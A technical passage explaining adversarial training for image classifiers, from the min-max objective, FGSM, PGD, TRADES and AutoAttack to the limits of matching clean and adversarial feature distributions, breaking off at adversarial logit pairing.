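# Matching clean and adversarial feature distributions in adversarial training

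## Adversarial training and the per-example robust loss

Adversarial training trains a classifier, usually a neural network for images, so that small deliberate changes to an image do not change its answer. An attack alters each training image to raise the network's error, and the network then learns from the altered image with the original label. Ordinary training gives very little protection against such attacks. A network trained that way can classify most photographs correctly but fail on nearly all of them after changes that a person would hardly see.

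Adversarial training works on the network's input image and output label. A later family of methods tries to make the network's internal features on altered images resemble its features on clean ones, often for a whole batch of images at once. Judging what these methods add requires knowing what adversarial training optimises and how researchers measure the result.

### The budget and the min-max objective

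An adversarial example is an input changed within a small allowed budget so that the classifier mislabels it. The most common budget limits the $\ell_\infty$ norm of the change, which is the largest change to any single number in the input. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs in ten classes, each image has 3,072 numbers and the usual budget is 8/255 (some papers write 0.031). An attack may change all of these numbers, each by at most 8 steps up or down on a scale from 0 to 255.

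In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) attributed the effect of such small changes to the nearly linear behaviour of neural networks. If a linear score has $n$ weights with average magnitude $m$, changing every input by $\varepsilon$ in the direction of its weight's sign shifts the score by $\varepsilon m n$. For a fixed $\varepsilon$, the shift therefore grows with the number of inputs. For a CIFAR-10 image with pixel values scaled to $[0, 1]$ and $\varepsilon = 8/255$, the shift is about $96m$.

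Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote the defender's problem as

$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon} L(\theta,\,x+\delta,\,y)\Big]$$

where $\theta$ stands for the network's weights, $x$ for an image, $y$ for its label, $\delta$ for the perturbation and $L$ for the classification loss (normally cross-entropy, minus the logarithm of the probability given to the right class). It is easiest to work from the inside out. For one image, find the allowed change that does the most harm and note the loss there. Average that loss over all images, then adjust the weights to bring the average down. The average is the per-example robust loss, and training that minimises it is min-max adversarial training.

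The maximum is inside the average, so each image's worst perturbation is chosen independently of the other images. If the per-example robust loss came close to zero, no allowed perturbation would fool the network on all but a tiny share of images. Nobody can compute the inner maximum exactly for a large network, so training uses an attack to approximate it.

### FGSM and PGD

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced, is the cheapest attack. It computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the image once and moves every input by the full budget in the direction that raises the loss:

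$$x' = x + \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta,x,y)\big)$$

This would be the worst perturbation if the loss were linear across the whole allowed box, but for a deep network it is only an estimate based on the gradient at one point.

Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many small steps instead:

1. Start from a random point inside the box around the image.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss at the current point.
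3. Move every input by a small step $\alpha$ in the direction of the gradient's sign.
4. Clip any input that has strayed more than $\varepsilon$ from its original value.
5. Go back to the second step until the steps run out.

On CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues trained with seven steps of size 2 and a budget of 8. Seven such steps could move a pixel value 14 away from its start, so clipping is needed to keep the change within the budget. Each weight update takes about eight gradient computations instead of one. Their network classified 87.3% of clean test images correctly (clean accuracy), compared with 95.2% for the same architecture after ordinary training. Its robust accuracy, meaning accuracy under a stated attack and budget, was 56.1% against FGSM and 45.8% against a 20-step PGD.

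To test whether PGD comes close to the true maximum loss, Mądry and colleagues restarted it 100,000 times around each of five images per dataset. The final losses were tightly clustered, with no outliers. They therefore conjectured that no other attack using only gradients would do much better, though they conceded that isolated points with much higher loss might exist. An attack can only show that a network is vulnerable, so any robust accuracy measured with an attack is an upper bound on the true value.

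### A linear classifier on two inputs

The whole calculation is short for a linear classifier, such as one that computes the score $s = 2x_1 - x_2$ and predicts $+1$ when the score is positive and $-1$ otherwise. The point $x = (0.6,\,0.4)$ with label $y=+1$ has a score of 0.8 and a logistic loss $\log(1+e^{-ys})$ of 0.371.

The worst perturbation lowers $x_1$, whose weight is positive, and raises $x_2$, whose weight is negative, each by the full $\varepsilon$. This lowers the score by $\varepsilon$ times the sum of the absolute weights, which is $3\varepsilon$ here.

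| Budget $\varepsilon$ | Perturbed input | Score | Loss | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0.6, 0.4) | 0.8 | 0.371 | right |
| 0.1 | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.5 | 0.474 | right |
| 0.3 | (0.3, 0.7) | −0.1 | 0.744 | wrong |

The point's margin, measured in the $\ell_\infty$ norm, is $0.8/3 \approx 0.267$. Any larger budget lets an attack flip the answer. For a general linear classifier with weights $w$ and offset $b$, the worst-case loss is $\log\big(1+e^{\,\varepsilon\|w\|_1 - y(w\cdot x+b)}\big)$, and FGSM finds it exactly. (The version Goodfellow and colleagues printed is right only for $y=+1$.)

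Doubling both weights lowers the clean loss to 0.184 but leaves the margin at 0.267, because the score and the sum of the weights both double. A classifier can therefore look more confident without becoming harder to fool. This effect also causes problems in robustness tests.

### Features and the classifier head

Methods that act on features split the network into two parts, $f(x) = h(g(x))$. The feature extractor $g$ turns the image into a list of numbers, the features. The classifier head $h$, usually a single linear layer, turns the features into one score per class, the logits, and a softmax function converts the logits into probabilities. The split can be made at different layers. Zhang and Wang (2019), in *Defense Against Adversarial Attacks Using Feature Scattering-based Adversarial Training*, treated everything before the softmax as the extractor, so their features are the logits.

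The per-example robust loss has no explicit term in $g$. It constrains the features only through the head's output, so two networks with quite different features can have the same robust loss.

### TRADES and the price in clean accuracy

The method called TRADES already moves part of the way from labels towards comparing clean and perturbed images. Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, split the robust error of a two-class classifier into two parts:

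$$R_{\text{rob}} = R_{\text{nat}} + R_{\text{bdy}}$$

The natural error $R_{\text{nat}}$ is the share of examples that the classifier gets wrong with no attack at all. The boundary error $R_{\text{bdy}}$ is the share that it gets right but that lie within $\varepsilon$ of the decision boundary, where an attack can push them across. TRADES gives each part its own term in the training loss:

$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}\Big[L\big(f(x),y\big) + \beta \max_{\|x'-x\|_\infty\le\varepsilon} D\big(f(x),f(x')\big)\Big]$$

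The first term is the ordinary loss on the clean image. The second penalises the largest change in the predicted probabilities that an attack can cause, whether or not the prediction was right. $D$ measures the difference between two sets of probabilities; *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (2020) uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two sets are identical. $\beta$ sets the relative weight of the two terms.

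The label appears only in the first term, so the attack inside TRADES doesn't use it. The difference between the clean and perturbed outputs is zero at the clean image, and so is its gradient, so Zhang and colleagues start the attack from a slightly noisy copy. The penalty still compares each example only with its own perturbed version. Later methods move this comparison from the output probabilities to the features.

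Zhang and colleagues varied $\beta$ on CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18, a common mid-sized image network, and measured robust accuracy with a 20-step PGD:

| Weight $\beta$ | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91.31% | 26.53% |
| 1 | 87.01% | 44.68% |
| 5 | 81.72% | 50.64% |

Going from 0.1 to 1 raised robust accuracy by 18 points and lowered clean accuracy by about 4. Going from 1 to 5 raised robust accuracy by only 6 more points and lowered clean accuracy by another 5. On MNIST, a much easier dataset of handwritten digits, robust accuracy rose from 91.09% to 95.65% over the same range, while clean accuracy fell by only a quarter of a point. A method's higher robust accuracy may therefore reflect only a different trade-off with clean accuracy, so a fair comparison needs both numbers.

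Some data make the conflict between clean and robust accuracy unavoidable. Zhang and colleagues constructed a line of points whose labels alternate in stretches of length $\varepsilon$. The most accurate classifier on clean points makes no errors there but misclassifies every point under attack. A classifier that always predicts "positive" is wrong half the time with or without an attack, which is the best possible robust error. Mądry and colleagues saw something similar in practice when their smallest networks, trained against PGD, assigned every image the same class. The constructed example does not prove that CIFAR-10 is like this, and classes of photographs probably don't alternate within 8/255 of each other.

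### Label leaking and gradient masking

A network can learn to classify images from the training attack correctly without becoming robust. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) found this on ImageNet in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*. Their network, trained on FGSM images, got 76.6% of clean images right and 88.7% of FGSM images at a budget of 8, so the attack appeared to help. They called this effect label leaking. FGSM uses the true label to build the perturbation, in such a regular way that the network can learn to recognise the label from the perturbation. In their experiments, the effect vanished when the attack did not use the true label or when it took many steps.

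That explanation is not settled. *Cascade Adversarial Machine Learning Regularized with a Unified Embedding* (2017) reports the same effect with attacks that did not use the true label. It suggests instead that, after one-step adversarial training, a step along the clean image's gradient can lower the loss. If so, the effect comes from the shape of the loss around each image, and hiding the label from the attack would not prevent it.

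Gradient masking is also a problem with the shape of the loss. The model's gradients mislead an attack, so the model looks more robust than it is. Training against FGSM can cause this by accident, because a model can make the loss small at the point where FGSM lands either by becoming robust or by bending the loss surface so that FGSM lands somewhere harmless. *On Norm-Agnostic Robustness of Adversarial Training* (2019) describes the bent surface as a "degenerate global minimum", with a low loss at the FGSM point and a much higher one elsewhere in the box. Plots in *Ensemble Adversarial Training* (2017) show the bending as sharp curvature around the data points. PGD training seems largely to avoid the problem. In the experiments of *Regularizers for Single-step Adversarial Training* (2020), the losses on FGSM and PGD images stayed close both early and late in PGD training, but a large gap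 opened up during FGSM training.

Masking fooled many researchers. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defences from a single conference and found that seven relied on it. Operations with no usable derivative cause it, as does randomness at test time, as do computations so deep that gradients vanish or explode. With attacks adapted to each cause they broke six of the seven completely and one partially. They also listed symptoms that anyone can check for:

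- A one-step attack does better than an iterative one.
- An attack with no access to the network's weights does better than one with full access.
- Random sampling inside the box finds errors that gradient attacks missed.
- A larger budget brings no more successes, or an unlimited one still leaves some images correctly classified.

Athalye and colleagues judged that PGD adversarial training does not mask gradients.

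### AutoAttack

Adapting an attack to every new defence takes skill and patience, and authors have little incentive to break their own work. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, offered a fixed test that needs no tuning. AutoAttack runs four attacks:

- **APGD on cross-entropy** is PGD with an automatic step size. It begins with large steps, halves them when progress stalls, and resumes from the best point found so far.
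- **Targeted APGD** uses the same search with a different loss and tries to push each image into each of nine wrong classes.
- **Targeted FAB** looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the answer, again with nine target classes.
- **Square Attack** uses no gradients. It tries random changes, up to 5,000 queries per image, and keeps those that help.

The different loss deals with the doubled weights of the linear example. Multiply all of a network's logits by 1,000 and every decision stays the same, but the probability of the chosen class gets so close to 1 that the cross-entropy gradient rounds to zero in the computer's arithmetic. PGD then has nothing to follow. Croce and Hein replaced cross-entropy with the difference of logits ratio:

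$$\mathrm{DLR} = -\,\frac{z_y - \max_{i\neq y} z_i}{z_{\pi_1}-z_{\pi_3}}$$

Here $z_y$ is the logit of the true class, and $z_{\pi_1}$ and $z_{\pi_3}$ are the largest and third-largest logits. Scaling all the logits changes the numerator and the denominator by the same factor, so the ratio stays the same. The targeted attack uses a variant with the target class's logit in the numerator.

AutoAttack combines four attacks because each of them fails badly against some defence. Against one defence, APGD on cross-entropy left accuracy at 89.48%, while targeted APGD reduced it to zero. Against another, FAB had no effect, leaving accuracy at 79.28%, while Square Attack reduced it to 20.44%. AutoAttack counts an image as robust only if all four attacks fail on it. On the second defence, this gave an accuracy of 18.50%, lower than under any single attack, because different attacks succeed on different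 images.

Croce and Hein ran the ensemble on 49 published models without random components. Robust accuracy was lower than the original papers reported for all but one model, and more than ten points lower for 13 of them. The drops were comparatively small for min-max adversarial training. The CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues went from a reported 47.04% to 44.04%, and TRADES, with a larger network than the ResNet-18 above, went from 56.43% to 53.08%. Croce and Hein recommended AutoAttack as a minimum test and did not claim it was the strongest possible attack.

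### Two complaints about min-max training

Work on feature-level methods is motivated by two criticisms of adversarial training, both of which need to be tested. The first is that adversarial training treats each example separately, and the second is that it fits the model to one attack.

Zhang and Wang object most directly to treating examples in isolation. Conventional attacks push each image towards the current decision boundary and ignore where the other images lie, which in their view distorts the structure of the data and wastes information about how examples relate. The worry is reasonable, but robust accuracy is also counted over single images, each under its own worst perturbation, so the per-example loss targets what the test measures. Examples also interact already, since they all train the same weights. The complaint therefore matters only if using information about the whole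 batch produces weights that resist attack better on unseen images. Zhang and Wang add that an attack without labels avoids label leaking, but this benefit depends on Kurakin and colleagues' disputed explanation of label leaking.

Training on a one-step attack clearly fits the network to that attack. The ImageNet network that Kurakin and colleagues trained this way scored 3.0% against an iterative version of the same attack at a budget of 8, hardly better than the 1.8% of a network with no adversarial training. PGD training has this problem much less, since AutoAttack lowered accuracy by three points. The stronger objection to PGD training concerns the budget. Athalye and colleagues note that training on $\ell_\infty$ perturbations alone gives only limited robustness to attacks that measure distance differently. Acting on features does not by itself avoid either problem, because a feature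 penalty still needs an attack, with some budget, to produce the perturbed images whose features it compares.

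## What matching two feature distributions does and does not guarantee

Feature-matching methods generate attacked images as in min-max training, but train the network to bring the features of those images (the adversarial features) closer to those of clean images. Some methods do this in place of a classification loss on attacked images, others alongside it. The reasoning is that the head already classifies clean features well, so it should do equally well on adversarial features that match them. Whether this holds depends on what counts as a match and on which attack produced the images.

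### Paired, class-conditional and marginal matching

Most of these methods minimise some version of

$$\mathbb{E}\big[L\big(h(g(x)),\,y\big)\big]+\beta\,D$$

The first term is the ordinary classification loss on clean images. $D$ penalizes the mismatch between clean and adversarial features, and $\beta$ sets its weight, as in TRADES. The attack runs against the current network, so the attacked images change whenever its weights do.

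The penalty comes in three kinds. Let $P$ and $Q$ be the distributions of clean features $g(x)$ and adversarial features $g(x')$ over all the data, and let $P_y$ and $Q_y$ be the corresponding distributions within class $y$, which makes up a share $\pi_y$ of the data. Let $d$ be any distance between distributions that is zero only when they are equal.

| Matching | Penalty $D$ | Zero exactly when |
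|---|---|---|
| Paired | $\mathbb{E}\,\lVert g(x)-g(x')\rVert$ | every image keeps its own features |
| Class-conditional | $\sum_y \pi_y\, d(P_y,Q_y)$ | every class keeps its distribution of features |
| Marginal | $d(P,Q)$ | the pooled distributions are equal |

An attack does not change the labels, so each class makes up the same share of the clean images as of the attacked images. If the paired penalty is zero, the class-conditional penalty is therefore zero, and so is the marginal penalty. Neither converse holds. Suppose a class has two images with features at 1 and 3, and the attack swaps their features. The class-conditional penalty is zero, but the average paired distance is 2. A head with its boundary at 0 still classifies both images correctly, so the paired penalty is positive even though the change is harmless.

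All three penalties are also zero if the extractor gives every image the same features. *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation* (Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues, 2019) uses this as its simplest example of matching that achieves nothing. A low clean loss rules it out, because no head can separate classes with identical features. The harder case is a network that has a low clean loss and a zero penalty but still fails under attack.

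### A class swap

Suppose two classes are equally likely. Class A has features at −1, class B has features at +1, and the head predicts A for negative features and B for positive ones. If the attack moves every A feature to +1 and every B feature to −1, half of the features are at −1 and half at +1 in both the clean and adversarial distributions. The marginal penalty is therefore zero, although clean accuracy is 100% and robust accuracy is 0%. The paired and class-conditional penalties are both positive because the features of every image, and so of each class, have moved by 2.

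Even a linear extractor can behave like this. If one B image is at $(0.6,\,0.4)$, one A image is at $(-0.6,\,-0.4)$, and the score of the earlier linear classifier is rescaled to $g(x)=2.5x_1-1.25x_2$, the clean features are +1 for B and −1 for A. With an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 8/15 (about 0.533), the worst perturbation shifts each feature by $3.75\times 8/15=2$, so the two features swap values.

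A robust classifier exists for the same data and budget. The extractor $g(x)=x_1/0.6$ also puts the clean features at +1 and −1, but the attack can shift them by at most 0.89, so they stay on the right side of zero. To compare the penalties in one unit, we measure the paired gap as the average distance an image's feature moves. For the gap between the two distributions, we sort both lists of features and average the differences between values of equal rank.

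| Extractor | Adversarial features of A and B | Robust accuracy | Marginal gap | Class-conditional gap | Paired gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $2.5x_1-1.25x_2$ | +1, −1 | 0% | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| $x_1/0.6$ | −0.11, +0.11 | 100% | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.89 |

The clean loss is the same in both rows, so an objective with a marginal penalty favours the extractor that fails on every attacked image. Multiplying that extractor's output by ten lowers the clean loss to about 0.00005 and keeps the clean and adversarial marginals identical. Larger factors bring the whole objective arbitrarily close to zero while robust accuracy stays at 0%.

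Training could even move the features towards the swap. Suppose the clean features stay at −1 and +1, and the attack shifts each of them by $s$ towards the other class. The paired and class-conditional gaps both equal $s$, so reducing them always makes the feature less sensitive. The marginal gap grows with $s$ only up to $s=1$, where the adversarial features reach the decision boundary. It then shrinks to zero at $s=2$, which is the swap, and grows again after that. Gradient descent on the marginal gap therefore leads to the swap from any $s$ above 1, and an undefended network starts above 1 on nearly every image.

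Real networks have hundreds of features and usually more than two classes, so an exact swap is much harder to reach. *Adversarial Feature Desensitization* (Bashivan, Bayat and colleagues, 2020) matches features using a domain discriminator, a network trained to tell clean features from adversarial ones. On MNIST, under a PGD attack with a budget of 0.3, robust accuracy was 90.73% when the discriminator received only the features, so matching the marginal distributions clearly didn't produce a swap there. Accuracy was higher, at 97.03%, when the discriminator also received the class label.

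The logical order of the three penalties doesn't predict which works best in practice. Bashivan and colleagues tried a paired penalty on MNIST, but it reached only about 80% and performed poorly against stronger attacks. This was a single side experiment, so it's weak evidence against paired matching in general.

### The bound from domain adaptation

The theoretical case for marginal matching comes from domain adaptation, the problem of training a classifier on labelled data from one source and using it on data from another, such as building a spam filter from one group's email and giving it to a new user. In *A theory of learning from different domains* (2010), Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues bounded the error on the new data. Bashivan and colleagues applied this bound to adversarial examples, treating clean images as the labelled source and attacked images as the new data.

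The bound needs the following premises:

- The feature extractor is fixed, so $P$ and $Q$ are two fixed distributions.
- The head $h$ comes from a fixed set $\mathcal{H}$, such as all linear classifiers on the features.
- Error means the probability of a wrong class. Write $e_{\text{clean}}(h)$ for the error on clean features and $e_{\text{adv}}(h)$ for the error on adversarial features.

It also needs a way to compare $P$ and $Q$. Take any two heads in $\mathcal{H}$ and find how often they disagree on clean features and how often they disagree on adversarial features. The $\mathcal{H}\Delta\mathcal{H}$ divergence is twice the largest difference between these two rates over all pairs of heads:

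$$d_{\mathcal{H}\Delta\mathcal{H}}(P,Q)=2\sup_{h,h'\in\mathcal{H}}\Big|\Pr_{P}[h\neq h']-\Pr_{Q}[h\neq h']\Big|$$

If $P$ and $Q$ are equal, the divergence is zero. It can also be zero for quite different distributions if $\mathcal{H}$ is limited enough. If $\mathcal{H}$ contains only constant classifiers, the divergence is always zero, as Zhao and colleagues point out for a closely related divergence.

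The last ingredient is $\lambda$, the smallest combined error that any single head achieves on both kinds of features:

$$\lambda=\min_{h\in\mathcal{H}}\big[e_{\text{clean}}(h)+e_{\text{adv}}(h)\big]$$

Then every head in $\mathcal{H}$ satisfies

$$e_{\text{adv}}(h)\le e_{\text{clean}}(h)+\tfrac12\,d_{\mathcal{H}\Delta\mathcal{H}}(P,Q)+\lambda$$

The proof compares $h$ with $h^*$, the head that achieves $\lambda$:

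1. On adversarial features, $h$ can be wrong only where $h^*$ is wrong or where the two disagree. So $e_{\text{adv}}(h)$ is at most $e_{\text{adv}}(h^*)$ plus their rate of disagreement on $Q$.
2. By the definition of the divergence, that rate is at most their rate of disagreement on $P$ plus half the divergence.
3. On clean features, the two heads can disagree only where at least one of them is wrong. So their rate of disagreement on $P$ is at most $e_{\text{clean}}(h)+e_{\text{clean}}(h^*)$.

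Adding these up gives the bound, because the two errors of $h^*$ sum to $\lambda$. Ben-David and colleagues state the bound for two classes, but the same steps work for more than two.

In practice the divergence has to come from samples, and this adds a further term,

$$4\sqrt{\frac{2v\log(2m)+\log(2/\delta)}{m}}$$

where $m$ is the number of images of each kind, $1-\delta$ is the confidence level and $v$ is the VC dimension, a measure of how flexible the set of heads is. For a linear two-class head on 512 features, the number in a standard ResNet-18, $v$ is 513. With 50,000 images of each kind and 95% confidence, the term comes to about 1.9. An error rate can't exceed 1, so for a network of this size the bound is at best a guide to designing a training loss.

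### The constant in the bound

In the class swap, the clean error and the divergence are both 0, yet the adversarial error is 1. The bound still holds, so $\lambda$ must be at least 1, and it is exactly 1. The features at −1 come from clean As and attacked Bs. A head has to assign them all the same class, so it misclassifies one of the two groups. This adds one half to the combined error, and the features at +1 add the other half.

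Zhao and colleagues built the same failure with continuous distributions. Their source points are spread uniformly between −1 and 0, and their target points between 1 and 2. Class 1 is the upper half of the source and the lower half of the target. A classifier that outputs 1 between −0.5 and 1.5 classifies every point in both domains correctly, so $\lambda$ is 0. A feature map that shifts both sets onto the interval from 0 to 1 makes their distributions match perfectly, but the labels are then opposite at every point. Every classifier therefore has a combined error of exactly 1, so the map has raised $\lambda$ from 0 to 1. The feature map in the linear example does the same, since the sign of $x_1$ classifies all four of the original clean and attacked inputs correctly.

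Bashivan and colleagues describe the last term of the bound, $\lambda$, as "a constant term w.r.t. h". This is accurate while the extractor is fixed and only the head varies, but their method trains the extractor, and $\lambda$ depends on it. Lowering the clean error and the divergence can therefore raise $\lambda$ by just as much, and the increase would not be visible from measuring those two terms.

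They also assume that a single function from features to classes is correct for both clean and attacked images. No such function exists in the swap, where a feature of −1 corresponds to class A on a clean image and class B on an attacked one. If such a function exists and $\mathcal{H}$ contains it, $\lambda$ is zero and the bound becomes informative. But then a head can already classify every clean and attacked image correctly from the features, and the purpose of the training was to produce such features.

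Ordinary domain adaptation usually has to assume that $\lambda$ is small, because the target data have no labels. According to *Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations* (2019), successful adaptation often depends entirely on assumptions about quantities that nobody can observe. Adversarial training avoids this problem because an attacked image keeps the label of its original. One can therefore measure the adversarial error directly, or estimate $\lambda$ by training one head on both clean and adversarial features. Since these labels are available, matching is justified only if it generalises better than a loss on them.

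One known failure of marginal matching does not carry over to adversarial training. If two feature distributions match, the head must predict each class at the same rate in both. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (2019) notes this in an example where matching does worse than random guessing. When the true class shares differ between the domains, equal prediction rates force errors. Zhao and colleagues proved a lower bound on the combined error that grows with the difference in class shares. In their experiments on digit images, target accuracy rose for fewer than ten iterations and then declined. Clean and attacked copies of the same images have equal class shares, so this lower bound is zero. It is also zero for the class swap, which causes errors without changing the number of images in each class.

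Class information isn't always enough to prevent a swap. In *Class-Aware Domain Adaptation for Improving Adversarial Robustness*, Hou, Liu and colleagues (2020) noted that an ordinary domain discriminator gives "no guarantee" that adversarial examples of one class end up near each other. Alongside the clean loss and the discriminator, they therefore train an extra classifier to predict each adversarial example's true class from its features. This classifier is trained only on adversarial examples and shares no weights with the head used at test time. In the swap, it can learn to classify −1 as B while the head still classifies −1 as A. Both classification losses can then approach zero with the discriminator at chance, while robust accuracy remains 0%.

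Training the head to classify the adversarial features correctly fixes this, because no single rule can fit both the clean and adversarial features when their classes are swapped. Min-max adversarial training already uses this classification loss.

### Equal errors under class-conditional matching

Class-conditional matching supports a much cleaner result, with no constant. Fix one attack, and suppose that $P_y=Q_y$ for every class. Then for any head,

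$$e_{\text{adv}}(h)=\sum_y \pi_y\Pr_{Q_y}[h(z)\neq y]=\sum_y \pi_y\Pr_{P_y}[h(z)\neq y]=e_{\text{clean}}(h)$$

Every example in a class has the same correct label, so a given head's error rate on that class depends only on the distribution of the features $z$. If the clean and adversarial features have the same distribution within the class, the error rate is the same on both. This holds for any number of classes and any head, linear or not. Exact paired matching also guarantees equal error rates, because it makes $P_y$ and $Q_y$ equal.

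Approximate matching gives approximate equality:

$$\big|e_{\text{adv}}(h)-e_{\text{clean}}(h)\big|\le\sum_y \pi_y\,\mathrm{TV}(P_y,Q_y)$$

Here TV is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same set of features. If it averages 0.05 over the classes, accuracy under the attack is within five percentage points of clean accuracy. This does not guarantee that either accuracy is high, since a network can also close the gap by getting worse on clean images.

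The condition is hard to check during training because each batch contains few images per class. Bashivan and colleagues used batches of 128 images, which is about 13 per class on CIFAR-10 and about one per class on CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes. That is too few to show that two distributions over hundreds of features are equal, so a method has to combine evidence from many batches while the network keeps changing. Marginal matching can use all 128 images, but it estimates a quantity that doesn't control the error. Paired matching avoids this estimation problem because each image has its own target.

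### One attack or every attack

The equality holds for the attack that produced $Q$. A different attack produces different adversarial features, and matching $Q$ does not guarantee that their distribution matches the clean one.

An example with a one-dimensional input shows this. Suppose an image of class B has a feature of +1. As the input moves in the direction that raises the loss, the feature falls to −1 halfway to the edge of the budget and returns to +1 at the edge. FGSM always takes the full step, so it lands at the edge, where the feature is again +1. If every image behaves like this, all three penalties are zero and accuracy under FGSM equals clean accuracy, but an attack that takes half a step always succeeds. FGSM training can fail because of the same bend in the loss surface, and a feature penalty on FGSM images does not remove it.

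PGD, with its smaller steps, would probably find the dip. Matching PGD features is therefore a better approximation, but the logic is unchanged. To cover every attack in the budget, the inequality has to hold for the worst of them:

$$e_{\text{rob}}(h)\le e_{\text{clean}}(h)+\max_{a}\sum_y \pi_y\,\mathrm{TV}(P_y,Q_y^{a})$$

Here $e_{\text{rob}}$ is the error when each image gets its own worst perturbation, and $Q_y^{a}$ is the distribution of class-$y$ features under attack $a$. Making the right-hand side small means searching for the perturbations that cause the greatest mismatch and training against them. This is the inner maximization of min-max training applied to the penalty, and it's no easier to compute exactly. TRADES runs such a search on the output probabilities. A method that instead attacks the classification loss and then measures the feature mismatch on the resulting images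 has only an average-case guarantee, for a typical image under one particular attack.

### The claim to minimise an upper bound

Bashivan and colleagues argue that their method should generalise better than min-max training to unseen and stronger attacks, because it minimises "a conservative upper bound on the adversarial error". Min-max training minimises a lower bound on the true adversarial error, since training attacks only approximate the maximum loss.

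They are right about min-max training, but their method has the same weakness. Their $Q$ is the distribution of features under a PGD attack, so the domain-adaptation bound limits only the error under PGD. If the strongest possible attack causes a 60% error rate and PGD causes 40%, a valid upper bound on the PGD error might be 45%, well below the 60% that the strongest attack causes.

The quantity they minimise may not be an upper bound on the PGD error, because it leaves out $\lambda$. They also estimate the divergence with a trained discriminator. The divergence is defined by the best discriminator in the set, so a weaker one underestimates it and, like an imperfect attack, makes the network look safer than it is. Ben-David and colleagues note that finding the best discriminator is computationally intractable for most reasonable sets of classifiers.

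The idea has some experimental support. Bashivan and colleagues trained a discriminator on PGD features from CIFAR-10 at a budget of 0.031 and used it to estimate the divergence for other attacks and budgets. The estimates closely tracked the gap between adversarial and clean error, even for attacks not used in training. This fits the class-conditional result, since their discriminator receives the class label, so its estimate is sensitive to a swap. However, they measured this correlation on networks trained with their own method, and it doesn't establish a bound.

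Their results under AutoAttack are a more direct test. The better of their two versions scored 59.38% on CIFAR-10 under PGD and 37.33% under AutoAttack, a drop of 22 points. In the same experiments, min-max training dropped by 4 points, from 40.07% to 36.14%, and TRADES by 10, from 53.3% to 43.48%. If the method controlled the error under stronger attacks, its drop should have been the smallest of the three. Bashivan and colleagues acknowledge in their discussion of limitations that the method isn't guaranteed to be robust to attacks they haven't tested.

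### The 2025 discrepancy theorem

A more recent theorem gets rid of the constant altogether. Zhang, Rubinstein and colleagues (2025), in *One Stone, Two Birds*, relate the expected loss on adversarial examples to the distance between the distributions of clean and adversarial images. The preprint, *DDAD* (2025), gives the result for two classes and the 0–1 loss, which is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one:

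$$R_{\text{adv}}(f)\le R_{\text{clean}}(f)+d_1(\mathcal{D}_C,\mathcal{D}_A)$$

$R_{\text{clean}}$ and $R_{\text{adv}}$ are the error rates of the classifier $f$ on clean and attacked images, whose distributions are $\mathcal{D}_C$ and $\mathcal{D}_A$. The distance $d_1$ is the $L^1$ divergence, which is twice the total variation distance.

The theorem assumes that no perturbation within the budget changes an image's true class, and that an attacked image has the same true class as its clean original. Together, these assumptions mean that one labelling rule is correct for both clean and attacked images. This is reasonable for photographs and a budget of 8/255, but it fails for the line of alternating labels that Zhang, Xing and colleagues constructed.

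The proof is short when both distributions share a labelling rule. Whether $f$ is wrong about an image then depends only on the image, so the two error rates are averages of the same 0-1 valued function. They therefore differ by at most the total variation distance between the distributions. This distance is half of $d_1$, so the theorem would hold with half the penalty. Ben-David and colleagues had already proved a more general form, with an extra term for the difference between the two labelling rules, which is zero under the theorem's assumptions.

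The theorem is correct but gives little help in training a classifier's features, because it compares images, and an attacked image is hardly ever identical to a clean one. When two distributions have no images in common, $d_1$ is 2, its maximum, and the bound allows any error rate. In the linear example, $d_1$ is 2 for both extractors, although one has 0% robust accuracy and the other has 100%.

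Applying the theorem to features instead of images would make the distance smaller, but a shared labelling rule would no longer be guaranteed. Two images of different classes can have the same features even when no perturbation changes a true class. The theorem then needs the extra term for the difference in labelling rules again, as in the version that Zhao and colleagues prove. In the class swap, this term equals 1.

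The theorem uses $d_1$, but Zhang, Rubinstein and colleagues minimise the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) because finite samples give poor estimates of $d_1$. MMD compares the averages of two distributions after a kernel has mapped them to a feature space. A small MMD does not imply a small $d_1$. For example, two point masses 0.01 apart have a $d_1$ of 2, but their MMD is about 0.01 with a Gaussian kernel of width 1. Zhang, Rubinstein and colleagues train their kernel to separate clean from attacked images, which should make it far more sensitive than the kernel in this example, but the theorem doesn't cover replacing $d_1$ with MMD.

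Zhang, Rubinstein and colleagues use the MMD to train a denoiser, which cleans up attacked images before they reach a fixed classifier. A denoiser that turned every attacked cat into a convincing clean dog, and every attacked dog into a cat, would match the distributions perfectly. The theorem's assumptions don't exclude this, because they limit what the attack can do to an image but not what the denoiser can do. The training objective also includes a classification loss on the denoised images, which discourages such swaps.

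## Penalties on each example's own features

Paired matching doesn't compare distributions, so any benefit comes only from its effect on the network's internals. The best-known method of this kind penalises class swaps, but it failed when other researchers tested it with stronger attacks.

### Adversarial logit pairing

Adversarial training gives an attacked photograph of a cat the label "cat", but nothing in the loss connects it with the particular photograph it came from. Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow (2018), in *Adversarial Logit Pairing*, added this connection through the logits:

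$$J(\theta)+\beta\,\frac1m\sum_{i=1}^m\big\lVert z(x_i)-z(x_i')\big\rVert^2$$

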